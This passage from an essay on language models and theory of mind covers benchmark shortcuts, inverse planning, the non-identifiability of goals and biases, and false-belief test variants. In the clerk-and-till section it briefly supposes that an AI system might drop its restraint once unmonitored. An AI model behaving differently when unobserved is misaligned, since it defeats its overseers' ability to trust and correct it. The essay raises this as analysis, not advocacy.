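The questions in Task 20 of bAbI, a collection of artificial stories, are about characters' motives, and a model could answer them perfectly without seeing them. In the Children's Book Test, a model must fill in a missing word, and on prepositions it did slightly better without the story. Who-did-What offers 3.5 answer choices on average, so guessing would be right less than a third of the time. CNN and SQuAD were much more resistant to shortcuts. The CNN dataset replaces names with placeholders, which makes it harder for a model to use what it has learned about particular people. A model's success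 with shortcuts therefore depends heavily on how the test is built.

Models can answer some questions without the passage by using knowledge of the world, as a well-read person could. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, attribute much of the models' success to such knowledge. With recent models, it is harder to tell whether success comes from a trick. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer choices from exam questions. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on grade-school science questions. Some of the written reasoning was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed what the question had been. On the science questions, the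 guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose the right answer and 9% when it chose a wrong one.

Balepur and colleagues can't exclude the possibility that some questions had leaked into the training data, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. But working out what an examiner meant to ask means inferring their intention, so a test designed to expose shortcuts may sometimes detect the ability that sceptics doubt. The models also scored much higher on the science questions when they could see the questions as well as the choices, so they weren't relying on the choices alone. Answer choices still distort the results of capable models. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance as long as models reasoned only before they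 saw the options.

### What text leaves out about people

Most text about decisions records the result of deliberation but not the deliberation itself. One employee resigns because of the pay and another because of the manager, and both write that they are grateful and have found a new opportunity. A model can predict such letters without distinguishing the two reasons, but anyone who wants to know whether a raise would have kept an employee has to distinguish them.

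*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes web text as a compressed representation of the thinking behind it and, like Andreas, treats that thinking as a hidden variable. It proposes having a model write plausible thoughts and adding them to the training text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) similarly includes a prompt for inserting missing background knowledge and reasoning between the two halves of a web document. Both approaches assume that web text leaves out much of the reasoning behind it, but that a model can learn to infer it. The second assumption is close to Andreas's claim.

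Text also seldom describes unprecedented situations. Stafford's *Predicting human behaviour* reports that the researcher Dokyun Lee compares language models with Newtonian mechanics. The same laws predict the path of a ball kicked in New York and of a rocket launched in Kenya, because they capture what causes the motion. In Lee's view, language models capture recorded behaviour without its causes, so they can reproduce known cases and fill in the gaps between them but have no basis for predicting cases outside that range. This argument assumes that fitting the records doesn't lead a network to the causes, which is the point in dispute. Lee also worries that nobody yet has data to check predictions about the situations where they would be most valuable, and this is harder to answer.

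The obvious reply is that explanations, plans and fiction are also text. People write diaries, minutes of meetings, court judgments and letters asking for advice, many of which explain reasons at length. Novelists describe what characters think before they act, and science fiction puts characters in situations nobody has experienced. Keller and Eisenmann add that a simple training objective doesn't have to produce simple processing. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

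The reply shows that text contains much deliberation, but not that the deliberation is accurate. Novelists write what they and their readers find believable, and people who explain a decision afterwards may be mistaken about why they made it.

### A patchwork of partial models

A language model could have a patchwork of partial agent models that work in some domains, and rely on surface regularities elsewhere. People write about jealous lovers and disappointed customers in so many variations that computing what such people will do may be more efficient for a network than storing the cases. They write much less about characters who learn things from security cameras, so a stock pattern may cover nearly all of those cases. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) distinguishes "model-based" methods, which infer mental states from a causal model, from "cue-based" methods, which map behaviour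 directly to mental states. On the patchwork view, a single language model uses both kinds of method.

People may do both as well. Aru and colleagues note that adults fall back on heuristics in theory-of-mind tasks when they are occupied with something else, and that psychologists distinguish an automatic, inflexible system from a flexible one that develops later. Language models' results are also uneven. Shapira, Levy and colleagues tested models on six tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* and found some theory-of-mind abilities, but these were far from robust. One of the models that Zhong and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on data without known shortcuts still scored 98% on basic questions about where a character thinks an object is but 76% on questions about characters' attitudes, though the attitude questions may be harder.

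Uneven results could also come from a model that has one general ability but often fails to use it. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) separates two steps in a theory-of-mind task, first determining whether and how deeply to reason about minds, and then making the right inference. The patchwork view also risks explaining everything, since its proponents can attribute any success to a partial model and any failure to a gap. To make the view testable, they have to specify in advance where the gaps are, for instance in domains where the training text is sparse or repetitive.

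### The theory people hold about one another

Training may instead produce a general model of agents that captures the theory people hold about one another rather than how they decide. Suppose shoppers tend to choose whichever item is at the end of the row, but their reviews praise its quality and never mention its position. A model trained on those reviews would predict, as most shoppers would, that rearranging the shelf makes no difference. It would derive behaviour from beliefs and goals, and could update its predictions when those changed, but it would be wrong about how the shoppers choose.

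This makes no difference for Sally, because the shared theory predicts her behavior correctly, but it matters where people's accounts of themselves are unreliable. A reader of Stafford's article points out that what people say in surveys and focus groups already differs from what they do, and that simulated respondents would recreate this gap. Experiments in which language models predict more rational choices than people actually make also fit this view.

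The view has a limit, because people also act through writing. A model learns how people argue, boast and lose their tempers online directly from millions of examples, whatever people's theories about such behavior. Text also includes statistics and reports of psychology experiments. The shared theory should therefore influence models most on behavior that people mostly describe in writing and seldom carry out there, such as what they do with money when nobody is watching.

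### Where the views disagree

The four views make different predictions on these points:

- If a small change to a familiar story alters what a character believes, a general agent model should change its answer accordingly, while a store of regularities should often give the answer to the original story. (Tomer Ullman, who tried such changes on GPT-3.5, argues that failures should outweigh a high average score.) On the patchwork view, success should depend on how much varied text covers the domain.
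- In a situation unlike anything in the training text, accuracy should hold up if the model has learned how people decide, and collapse if it has only stored regularities. If it has learned people's shared theory, it should make the same mistakes that human forecasters make.
- Where people act differently from how they expect people to act, a model that has learned the shared theory should predict the expected behaviour. A store of regularities should predict whichever behaviour the text mentions more often.
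- Inside the network, a general agent model, accurate or not, should have a representation of belief that serves many kinds of story, so that altering it changes predictions in all of them. A patchwork should have separate representations with narrower effects.
- Extra training on one kind of belief problem should help with very different kinds if the model has a general ability to improve, and mainly with similar ones if it has a patchwork.

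## Whether behaviour alone reveals beliefs and goals

A learner that looks for the beliefs and goals behind people's behaviour can still infer the wrong ones. Different goals often lead to the same behaviour in ordinary circumstances, so a learner may infer the wrong goals and then make wrong predictions in unusual circumstances. Cognitive scientists have described how an ideal observer would infer goals from actions, and computer scientists have shown that even this observer needs assumptions that it can't get from the actions.

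### Inverse planning

Planning starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works out which goal probably led to them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another in this way. An observer expects agents to pursue their goals fairly efficiently, and reverses this expectation with Bayes' rule, just as someone who sees Sally go to the box can infer that she probably saw Anne move the ball. The observer needs a probability for each goal before the agent has done anything, and also the probability of the actions given each goal, which requires a theory of how agents choose. If the theory were that agents always take the best action, one clumsy step could rule out the true goal. Baker and colleagues therefore use a noisy-choice rule, which makes better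 actions more likely without making any action impossible:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is what the agent can expect to gain from it, minus what it can expect to lose. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. An agent with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the best action. If β is 1 and one of two actions is worth 2 more than the other, the agent picks the better one 88% of the time.

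To predict what the agent will do next, the observer works out what each possible goal would lead to and weights the results by how probable each goal now is:

P(new action | past actions) = Σ P(new action | goal) × P(goal | past actions)

The observer can use the same formula to predict how an agent would act in new situations or under changed constraints. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) described an earlier version of the model that could already do this.

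In the 2009 experiments, people watched dots, described to them as intelligent aliens, move through simple mazes and judged which goal each was heading for. When an alien went around a solid wall, participants considered two of the goals about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that led towards one of these goals, participants considered that goal less likely, since an alien heading there would have gone through the gap. In another experiment, 23 participants saw an alien's past routes and predicted its route from a new starting point. Their judgments correlated at 0.96 with a model that allowed for intermediate stops, but at only 0.54 with a rule based on the alien's latest movement.

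This model doesn't represent beliefs separately, because the agent is assumed to see the whole maze. Beliefs make the problem harder. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may want a book and falsely believe that the library is open, or he may be almost sure that it's closed but need the book so badly that he goes anyway. A stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief, so an observer can't tell from the walk alone which explanation is right.

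Baker and colleagues tested a model that infers beliefs and desires together, using animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, the student walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. The model infers that the student most wanted the Mexican truck, which wasn't on campus that day, and had hoped to find it behind the building. Across the experiment, the model's inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. For a version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.11. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a later model that also infers what the agent perceives.

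These correlations measure how closely the model matches people's judgments about agents, not how often those judgments are right. The aliens and students were animated shapes moving along paths the experimenters designed. Most of the largest mismatches in the food-truck experiment came from paths that made no sense for a rational agent, and real people often take such paths.

### A clerk and a till

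Suppose a shop clerk can take 100 from a till. The penalty if someone catches him is 400, and the chance of this is p. He may also have an inner aversion to stealing, which counts against taking the money by an amount m. If leaving the money has a value of zero and β is 0.05, the noisy-choice rule gives

P(takes the money) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05(100 − 400p − m)))

A prudent clerk (m = 0) leaves the money alone only if the expected penalty is large enough. A principled clerk (m = 150) leaves it alone even when there is no risk, because his aversion outweighs the gain.

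| Chance of being caught | Prudent clerk takes it | Principled clerk takes it | Prediction from "clerks leave the till alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | Leaves it |
| 0.05 | 98% | 3% | Leaves it |
| 0 | 99% | 8% | Leaves it |

At p = 0.5, the two clerks behave almost identically. Suppose an observer initially thinks a clerk is equally likely to be prudent or principled, then sees the clerk leave the till alone on a hundred such evenings. A prudent clerk would do this about 51% of the time and a principled one practically always, so the observer should now be 66% confident that the clerk is principled. If p then drops to 0.05, the observer should predict a 35% chance of theft. A single evening of restraint at p = 0.05 is 54 times as likely from a principled clerk as from a prudent one, which makes it as strong evidence of principle as about 600 evenings of restraint at p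 = 0.5.

A learner that recomputes will therefore predict theft after supervision ends if it has inferred m = 0, but continued restraint if it has inferred m = 150. Similarly, the worry that an AI system might drop its restraint once nobody was watching would be justified if the system worked out its conduct from prudent goals. If it worked from principled goals, its restraint would mostly survive, and those goals would be a better reason for restraint than habit.

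Predicting restraint at p = 0.05 therefore doesn't show whether a learner has an agent model or only the surface regularity. A better test would change the situation so that the principle no longer applies. If the owner tells the clerk to take 100 from the till as his wages, both the penalty and the aversion disappear. Either clerk then takes the money 99% of the time, but the surface regularity still predicts that he leaves it.

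Beliefs complicate the inference from behaviour to goals, as they did for Harold. A prudent clerk who wrongly thinks the chance of being caught is 42.5%, when it is really 5%, takes the money 3% of the time, just as often as a principled clerk who knows the true figure. If someone tells them both the true figure, the prudent clerk steals more often and the principled clerk doesn't change.

The example also simplifies what a principle is by giving the principled clerk a fixed aversion to theft, m = 150. At p = 0.05, he is more likely than not to take any sum above 170. Another clerk's aversion might grow with the sum, and a third might never consider theft at all. An observer who has only seen tills with 100 in them can't tell these clerks apart.

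### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. The observer sees what someone does in various situations and tries to recover the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the behaviour is optimal and characterise all the reward functions that would make it so, of which there are usually a great many. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because then no action is better than any other. If a perfectly rational clerk never steals at p = 0.5, any m above −100 fits his behaviour, so he might even enjoy stealing. As a heuristic, Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour is better than the alternatives by the widest margin.

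Noisy choosers reveal more than perfect ones, because the frequency of their mistakes indicates how much they care. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that an observer can resolve the ambiguity for agents of roughly this kind after seeing them pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments. For example, suppose an observer finds that the clerk at the till takes the money 7.6% of the time when p = 0 and 2.9% of the time when p = 0.05. The log odds are −2.5 and −3.5. Raising the expected penalty by 20 lowered them by 1, so β is 1/20, or 0.05. At p = 0, then, −2.5 = 0.05(100 − m), so m is 150.

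The calculation assumes, without the observer having checked, that the clerk values money, knows p and follows the noisy-choice rule, among other things. It also requires accurate frequencies, but The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that people who apply these methods usually have only a sample of behaviour, especially when they study humans. At p = 0.5, the principled clerk steals about four times in a million evenings, which is too rare for an observer to measure in practice.

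### Why simplicity doesn't separate goals from biases

People also make predictable mistakes, such as planning badly, overrating themselves and giving in to temptation. An observer who treats these mistakes as random noise will infer the wrong goals, and more data will only make the observer more confident in them. Correcting for the mistakes would mean inferring how people choose as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour isn't enough to infer both, even with a preference for simple explanations.

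Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (f, R). R is the reward function, and f is the planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if f(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer already knows the person's entire policy.

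"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. Behaviour therefore doesn't restrict what a person's goals could be unless the observer assumes something about the planner. Without such an assumption, an assistant that tried to serve the person's goals couldn't rule out a regret of at least half the maximum possible.

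The usual response to such results is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their main result, which they state informally, concerns a reasonable pair (f, R), meaning one that fits human judgments about which of the person's actions are rational and which are biased. Some degenerate pairs with the same policy are simpler than (f, R), and a pair with the opposite reward function, −R, has similar complexity to (f, R).

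The degenerate pairs are easy to construct:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner follows π regardless of the reward function.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

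The degenerate pairs are simple because each can be built from the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair. One more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, makes that program output π, and a few more turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair therefore needs at most a few more instructions than the simplest compatible pair. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one a single symbol could stand for the true pair.

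The opposite reward function, −R, can be paired with a planner −f that does with any reward function what f would do with its negative. Applying −f to −R reverses the sign twice, so it gives f(R), which is π. The reversal adds almost nothing to the program's length. In the till example, this would be a clerk who hates money, wants to be punished and reliably picks what he wants less. The value of theft and β both change sign, so their product stays the same and the formula gives the same chance of theft for every p. Experiments that vary the risk therefore cannot distinguish him from an ordinary clerk.

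Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that a reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They mainly argue that a reasonable pair has to specify which behaviour counts as biased, and by how much. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would need to reproduce such details and classify them as errors, whereas a degenerate pair only reproduces them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgments about rationality differ between cultures and even within one person.

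The conjecture is the weakest part of the case. A full account of someone's biases is long, but so is a full description of their behaviour, and the account could still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. This would be likely if brains produced behaviour by planning towards goals. The conjecture's reasoning also seems to imply that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics, since one could replace them with a "law" that lists everything that happens. Few people accept that conclusion. But the result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture, because when two pairs differ by only a few instructions, the choice of programming language can determine which is simpler.

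All compatible pairs of goals and biases produce the same policy, so an observer who knows the policy can predict behaviour without choosing between them. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction between predicting people and working out their preferences in order to satisfy them. Pretraining rewards only prediction, so it doesn't directly train a language model to separate goals from biases correctly.

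The separation still matters. The theorem assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, but training text covers only some situations. Explanations that fit the text equally well can predict different behaviour elsewhere, as with the prudent and principled clerks when supervision ends. A system meant to pursue someone's goals more competently than they do also has to identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

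### What text adds

People routinely agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about this, which they haven't learned from observing behaviour. Text is full of such assumptions, because writers classify behaviour as they describe it. A novelist who writes that a character drank too much and regretted it tells the reader that the drinking was a lapse and not what the character most wanted. On this point, a language model is in a better position than the observer in the theorem. *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a short restatement of the Occam's razor argument, suggests that an AI system that understood human concepts might need little more than a reference to a suitable collection of material to get these assumptions.

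Text also contains people's stated reasons, but writing is itself an action. On Andreas's account, it serves the writer's desires, so a reader has to apply inverse planning to it too. A principled clerk might write that he would never take money that isn't his, but a prudent clerk who wants his employer's trust has good reason to write the same sentence. If 90% of principled clerks and 80% of prudent ones would write it, reading it should raise an observer's confidence that a clerk is principled from 50% to only 53%. A clerk's anonymous admission that he would steal if he could get away with it is better evidence, since he gains little by making it up.

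Stated reasons can also be sincere rationalisations, which make a choice look sensible but don't describe what caused it. A clerk who has always worked under supervision may attribute his honesty to principle, though he has never been able to test this. A model that learned from many such accounts would infer too high a value of m and predict that people will be honest in situations where they steal. Accounts by cynical writers would lower its estimate.

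Rare lapses are harder to explain away. Over 25,000 evenings at p = 0.5, prudent clerks would take the money about 167 times, and principled clerks would probably not take it at all. No single employer watches that many evenings closely, but text brings together court reports, confessions and gossip about a great many people. A model trained on it could in principle learn from lapses that any one observer would dismiss as noise. But thefts mostly enter the record when someone notices them. At p = 0.05, only one theft in twenty comes to light at the time, so the record is least complete where the two kinds of clerk differ most. A lapse may also have a cause that the formula omits, such as a sick child.

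Stories can describe cases that records miss. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd, often called Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that anyone with such a ring would steal. In the till example, the ring sets p to zero, and a clerk is then more likely than not to take the money if m is below 100. Glaucon is in effect claiming that everyone's m is below 100, or would be for a large enough prize. Socrates replies that a just person would be better off staying just even with the ring.

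A language model trained on this argument and its many later versions has seen descriptions of how both clerks act when unobserved, where their behaviour differs. It therefore doesn't have to extrapolate from supervised shops alone, and could represent prudent and principled restraint as distinct possibilities. The stories aren't evidence of how common each kind of person is, because Plato recorded his characters' beliefs about human nature, not observations of what people did. Reports of experiments in which people could take money unobserved are better evidence, but they make up a tiny share of the text. A model would have to give them more weight than the far more numerous passages in which people describe how honest they are.

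## False-belief tests and what small changes do to them

In a false-belief test, the character's goal is simple and usually obvious, so the main task is to work out what the character believes. Giving a model the test along with slightly changed versions is therefore a convenient way to check whether it recomputes that belief when the details change. Researchers have disagreed since early 2023 about whether language models pass this check, and the evidence has shifted as the models have improved.

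### Forty newly written tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to 11 language models. The paper first circulated as "Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models", and a journal published the final version in 2024. In some tasks, someone moves an object, as in Sally's story. In others, a character finds a closed container whose label doesn't match its contents. Older collections of these stories were probably in the models' training data, so a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote new ones, as Keller and Eisenmann explain.

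Each task in the later version consists of eight stories. In one, a character has a false belief. Three are closely matched controls in which the belief is true, and the other four are reversed versions of these. A model solves the task only if it correctly completes all 16 prompts about the stories. A model that always answers as if the character is mistaken fails the controls, and one that picks between two answers at random would solve about one task in 65,000.

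The smaller and older models solved no tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3 (November 2022 version) and GPT-3.5 (March 2023 version) solved 20%. GPT-4 (June 2023 version) solved 75%, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-olds. The comparison is rough because the children were tested in earlier studies, on different tasks. The strict scoring magnifies differences between models. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of single prompts right would solve 19% of the tasks, and one that got 98% right would solve 72%. GPT-4's lead may therefore come from a modest improvement on each prompt.

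GPT-4 also performed at or above human level on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection in a 2024 comparison that Hu and colleagues list. Kosinski argued from results like these that either language models that pass the standard tests have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it and psychologists should reconsider what they have concluded about children. He preferred to accept the tests as valid.

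### Eight changed stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied within weeks to the first version of Kosinski's paper, which used only false-belief stories and found that GPT-3.5 performed best. In one of the stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". When Sam opened the bag and looked inside, the model gave "popcorn" 100%. It therefore distinguished what was in the bag from what Sam would think was in it. In a third prompt, Sam was delighted to have found the bag, and the model gave "chocolate" 82% after "She loves eating".

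Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic, added that its contents were visible, and left the misleading label in place. Sam should now believe that the bag is full of popcorn, but GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. On the prompt about what she loves eating, it preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. A model that derived both answers from one belief wouldn't combine them, because a love of popcorn gives Sam no reason to be delighted at finding what she thinks is chocolate. Ullman had originally reported a failure on the second prompt too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in the text, which had made "chocolate" the more likely word.

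He made three more changes to this story and four to another. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, then Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. In the unchanged version, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98% both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look for it. The table shows the probability it assigned to the wrong answer in each changed version.

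| Change | What the character believes | What she loves eating, or where he will look |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
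| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The last change is the most informative because it adds almost nothing to the story. Mark put the cat in the box himself, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that he would think it was in the basket. Other versions are less clear. The story with the phone call still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, which fits poorly with his having believed Mark's call.

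### Should failures outweigh successes?

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, researchers shouldn't report that it multiplies with 99% accuracy, because the failure suggests it had stored the easy answers. He also thinks researchers should start from a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none.

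The rule works for multiplication because hardly anything except multiplying can go wrong in the test. A story about a transparent bag also requires knowing what transparency allows people to see. Ullman accepts that the failures on the cat stories may come from a poor grasp of the scene or of words such as "on", rather than of belief. People who can multiply also make mistakes on 213 × 261, and this doesn't show that they have only memorised the tables. A single failure is therefore weak evidence. GPT-3.5's failures are stronger evidence because it gave the answer to the original story each time, as a learner relying on a surface regularity would.

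Ullman also gives a fair answer to Kosinski's dilemma, rejecting the claim that test results must be interpreted the same way for children and machines. When people judge whether someone has a mind, they consider both the behaviour and what is probably producing it. A person who says "have a nice day" deserves a reply, but a recording of the same words does not. Similarly, a test may be a good guide to the minds of children, who learn from far less text than a language model, and a poor guide to machines.

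### Why GPT-4 failed

Ullman had tested one model on eight stories. Shapira and colleagues made his changes to all of Kosinski's original stories, writing up to four changed versions of each, and tested newer models. GPT-4 correctly answered 97.5% of the questions about the original object-moving stories. Its score fell to 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object, and 0% when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them.

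An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 93.8% on the questions about the other person, 71.4% on objects on the containers and 66.7% on transparent containers. The newer models did better on false beliefs and trusted testimony but worse on the rest. A model that has learned to expect characters to be mistaken would produce much of this pattern, though not GPT-4's success when the character hears about the move. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models could learn this expectation from text, which is biased towards surprises because people seldom write that someone looked for a thing and found it where it plainly was. Training models to be helpful may add to the problem by teaching them to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that the character can't read.

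GPT-4 did well on another set of stories, in which the label was correct and the character's belief was true. This doesn't show that it was following the character's belief, since repeating the label would also give the right answer.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues tried to find the exact step at which the models went wrong. They added one missing inference to the story at a time and checked whether accuracy recovered. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted, and the model is asked which of the two she loves eating. They ran each version of each story 20 times on GPT-4.

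| Text of the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

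Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still did worse than chance. Its accuracy rose to 90% only when the story said that she recognises the contents. The version in which she recognises the label has the same length and almost the same words, so the improvement didn't come from the extra sentence alone. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% when the story said that she recognises the contents.

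Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did something more sophisticated than matching patterns, since their additions made the stories no more similar to the classic ones. But the sentence about recognising also supplies what Anna knows, so GPT-4 only had to infer what she likes from that knowledge and her delight. It could use a belief stated in the story, but it often failed to infer that belief from what Anna was looking at. Pi and colleagues agree that inferring knowledge from sight is a crucial part of theory of mind. They also mention that people in a study by James Strachan and colleagues were relatively unsuccessful with transparent containers too, which is a complication for everyone who relies on these stories.

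### Forty-one models with public weights

Most of this evidence comes from a few commercial models. Their training data are secret, and some of the models are no longer available. Trott and colleagues used 41 models whose parameters anyone can download, the largest with about 32 billion. They took 12 scenarios in which one character moves another's belongings and wrote 16 versions of each, for a total of 192 passages. The versions varied whether the owner was present, the order of the places, and whether the final sentence was about what the owner "thinks" or where the owner "looks".

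Of the 41 models, 14 had probabilities that shifted reliably with the owner's knowledge, all in the right direction. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, favoured the right place in 74.5% of the passages. The average across all the models was 56.4%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The 613 people who each completed one passage were right 82.7% of the time.

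Trott and colleagues also tested whether the statistics of language, as these models had learned them, could fully explain people's answers. They predicted the answers from each model's probabilities for a passage, with and without information about whether the owner had seen the move. This information improved the predictions considerably for all 41 models, so people were responding to something about the owner's knowledge that the models' probabilities didn't capture.

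People and models both chose the place where the owner had left the object more often when the sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". The effect in people was in the middle of the range for the models. Writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or false, so a learner could pick up the association from text alone. People seem to use such associations in false-belief tests, along with their understanding of what the character saw.

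Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Seven further models, most with around 70 billion parameters, all responded to the owner's knowledge, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, no better than the best small model. Rephrasing the completion as a question raised the instruction-tuned models' average accuracy by less than three points. Trott and colleagues deliberately left out the strongest commercial models, so we don't know from these results how well those would do. The tested models also had to give their answer as the next word, without writing out intermediate steps.

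### Reasoning models and two stubborn changes

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four models that do write out such steps (GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude), as well as Claude with its reasoning switched off. All five setups gave perfect answers on versions of the Sally story. On stories that also require working out what one character thinks another believes, Grok-3-mini made the only mistake.

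Ullman's stories had been public for years by then, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. In one, a see-through shoe box contains toys but has "nike shoes" on its label. In others, the character can't read a road sign, has heard from a friend what is in the box, or wrote the label himself. They scored each answer together with its explanation, and gave half marks if a model corrected itself when asked to explain. The four reasoning models earned 91% of the available marks when two kinds of change were excluded. Claude earned all of them with reasoning and 70% without.

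Some of the lost marks are weak evidence about the models. For example, GPT-5 got no marks on a question about which way a driver will turn if he doesn't know the way and can't read the sign, but nothing in the story determines the answer.

The five systems failed almost every prompt with the two remaining changes. In one story from the appendix, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to an aquarium and leaves. Adu comes back and enters the room, not knowing what happened while he was away. The prompts are "Adu will look for the flower in the" and "Adu thinks the flower is in the". In the other story, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The intended answers are the aquarium and the suitcase, because Adu can see the flower as soon as he looks. Of the 20 scores, 18 were zero, and the other two were half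 marks for GPT-5 on the aquarium story.

The stories are more ambiguous than the scores make them seem. Neither story mentions Adu looking around or specifies how soon after he enters the prompts apply. When he opens the door, he presumably still thinks the flower is where he left it. People don't usually "look for" something in plain view, so the wording implies that he hasn't seen it yet. The sentence about what he doesn't know also suggests this. Ullman's version with the cat on the box did mention John looking around the room, and GPT-3.5 got his transparent-container version wrong even when he added that John looked carefully. De Haan and colleagues didn't test their versions on people. If many people also answered "bag" and "chest", the zeros would be evidence about the stories rather than the models.

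If the intended answers are right, the models' failures need an explanation. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. In their view, a person imagines the room and notices at once that the flower is visible, while a model has to derive this from the words in several steps. The rival explanation is that the models recognise a familiar kind of story and give its usual answer. Claude's summary of its reasoning supports this second explanation. In the summary, Claude listed the events in order, called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look where he had left the flower. De Haan and colleagues quote the summary and acknowledge the rival explanation, but prefer their own.

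Neither explanation fits the other results well. The story about the see-through shoe box also requires some visual imagination, and the reasoning models mostly got it right. A model that gave the usual answer to familiar stories would have failed when Lin phoned Adu to say that he would move the flower, but all four reasoning models got full marks there. In the successful cases, the text states how the character could know the truth. The shoe box story includes the words "you can see what is inside", and Lin tells Adu about the move on the phone. In the two stories that remained difficult, the reader has to notice that Adu could see the flower. This matches what Pi and colleagues found with GPT-4, and it suggests that the models fall back on the usual answer unless the text explicitly gives them a reason not to. Adding that Adu sees the aquarium as he walks in would test this directly.

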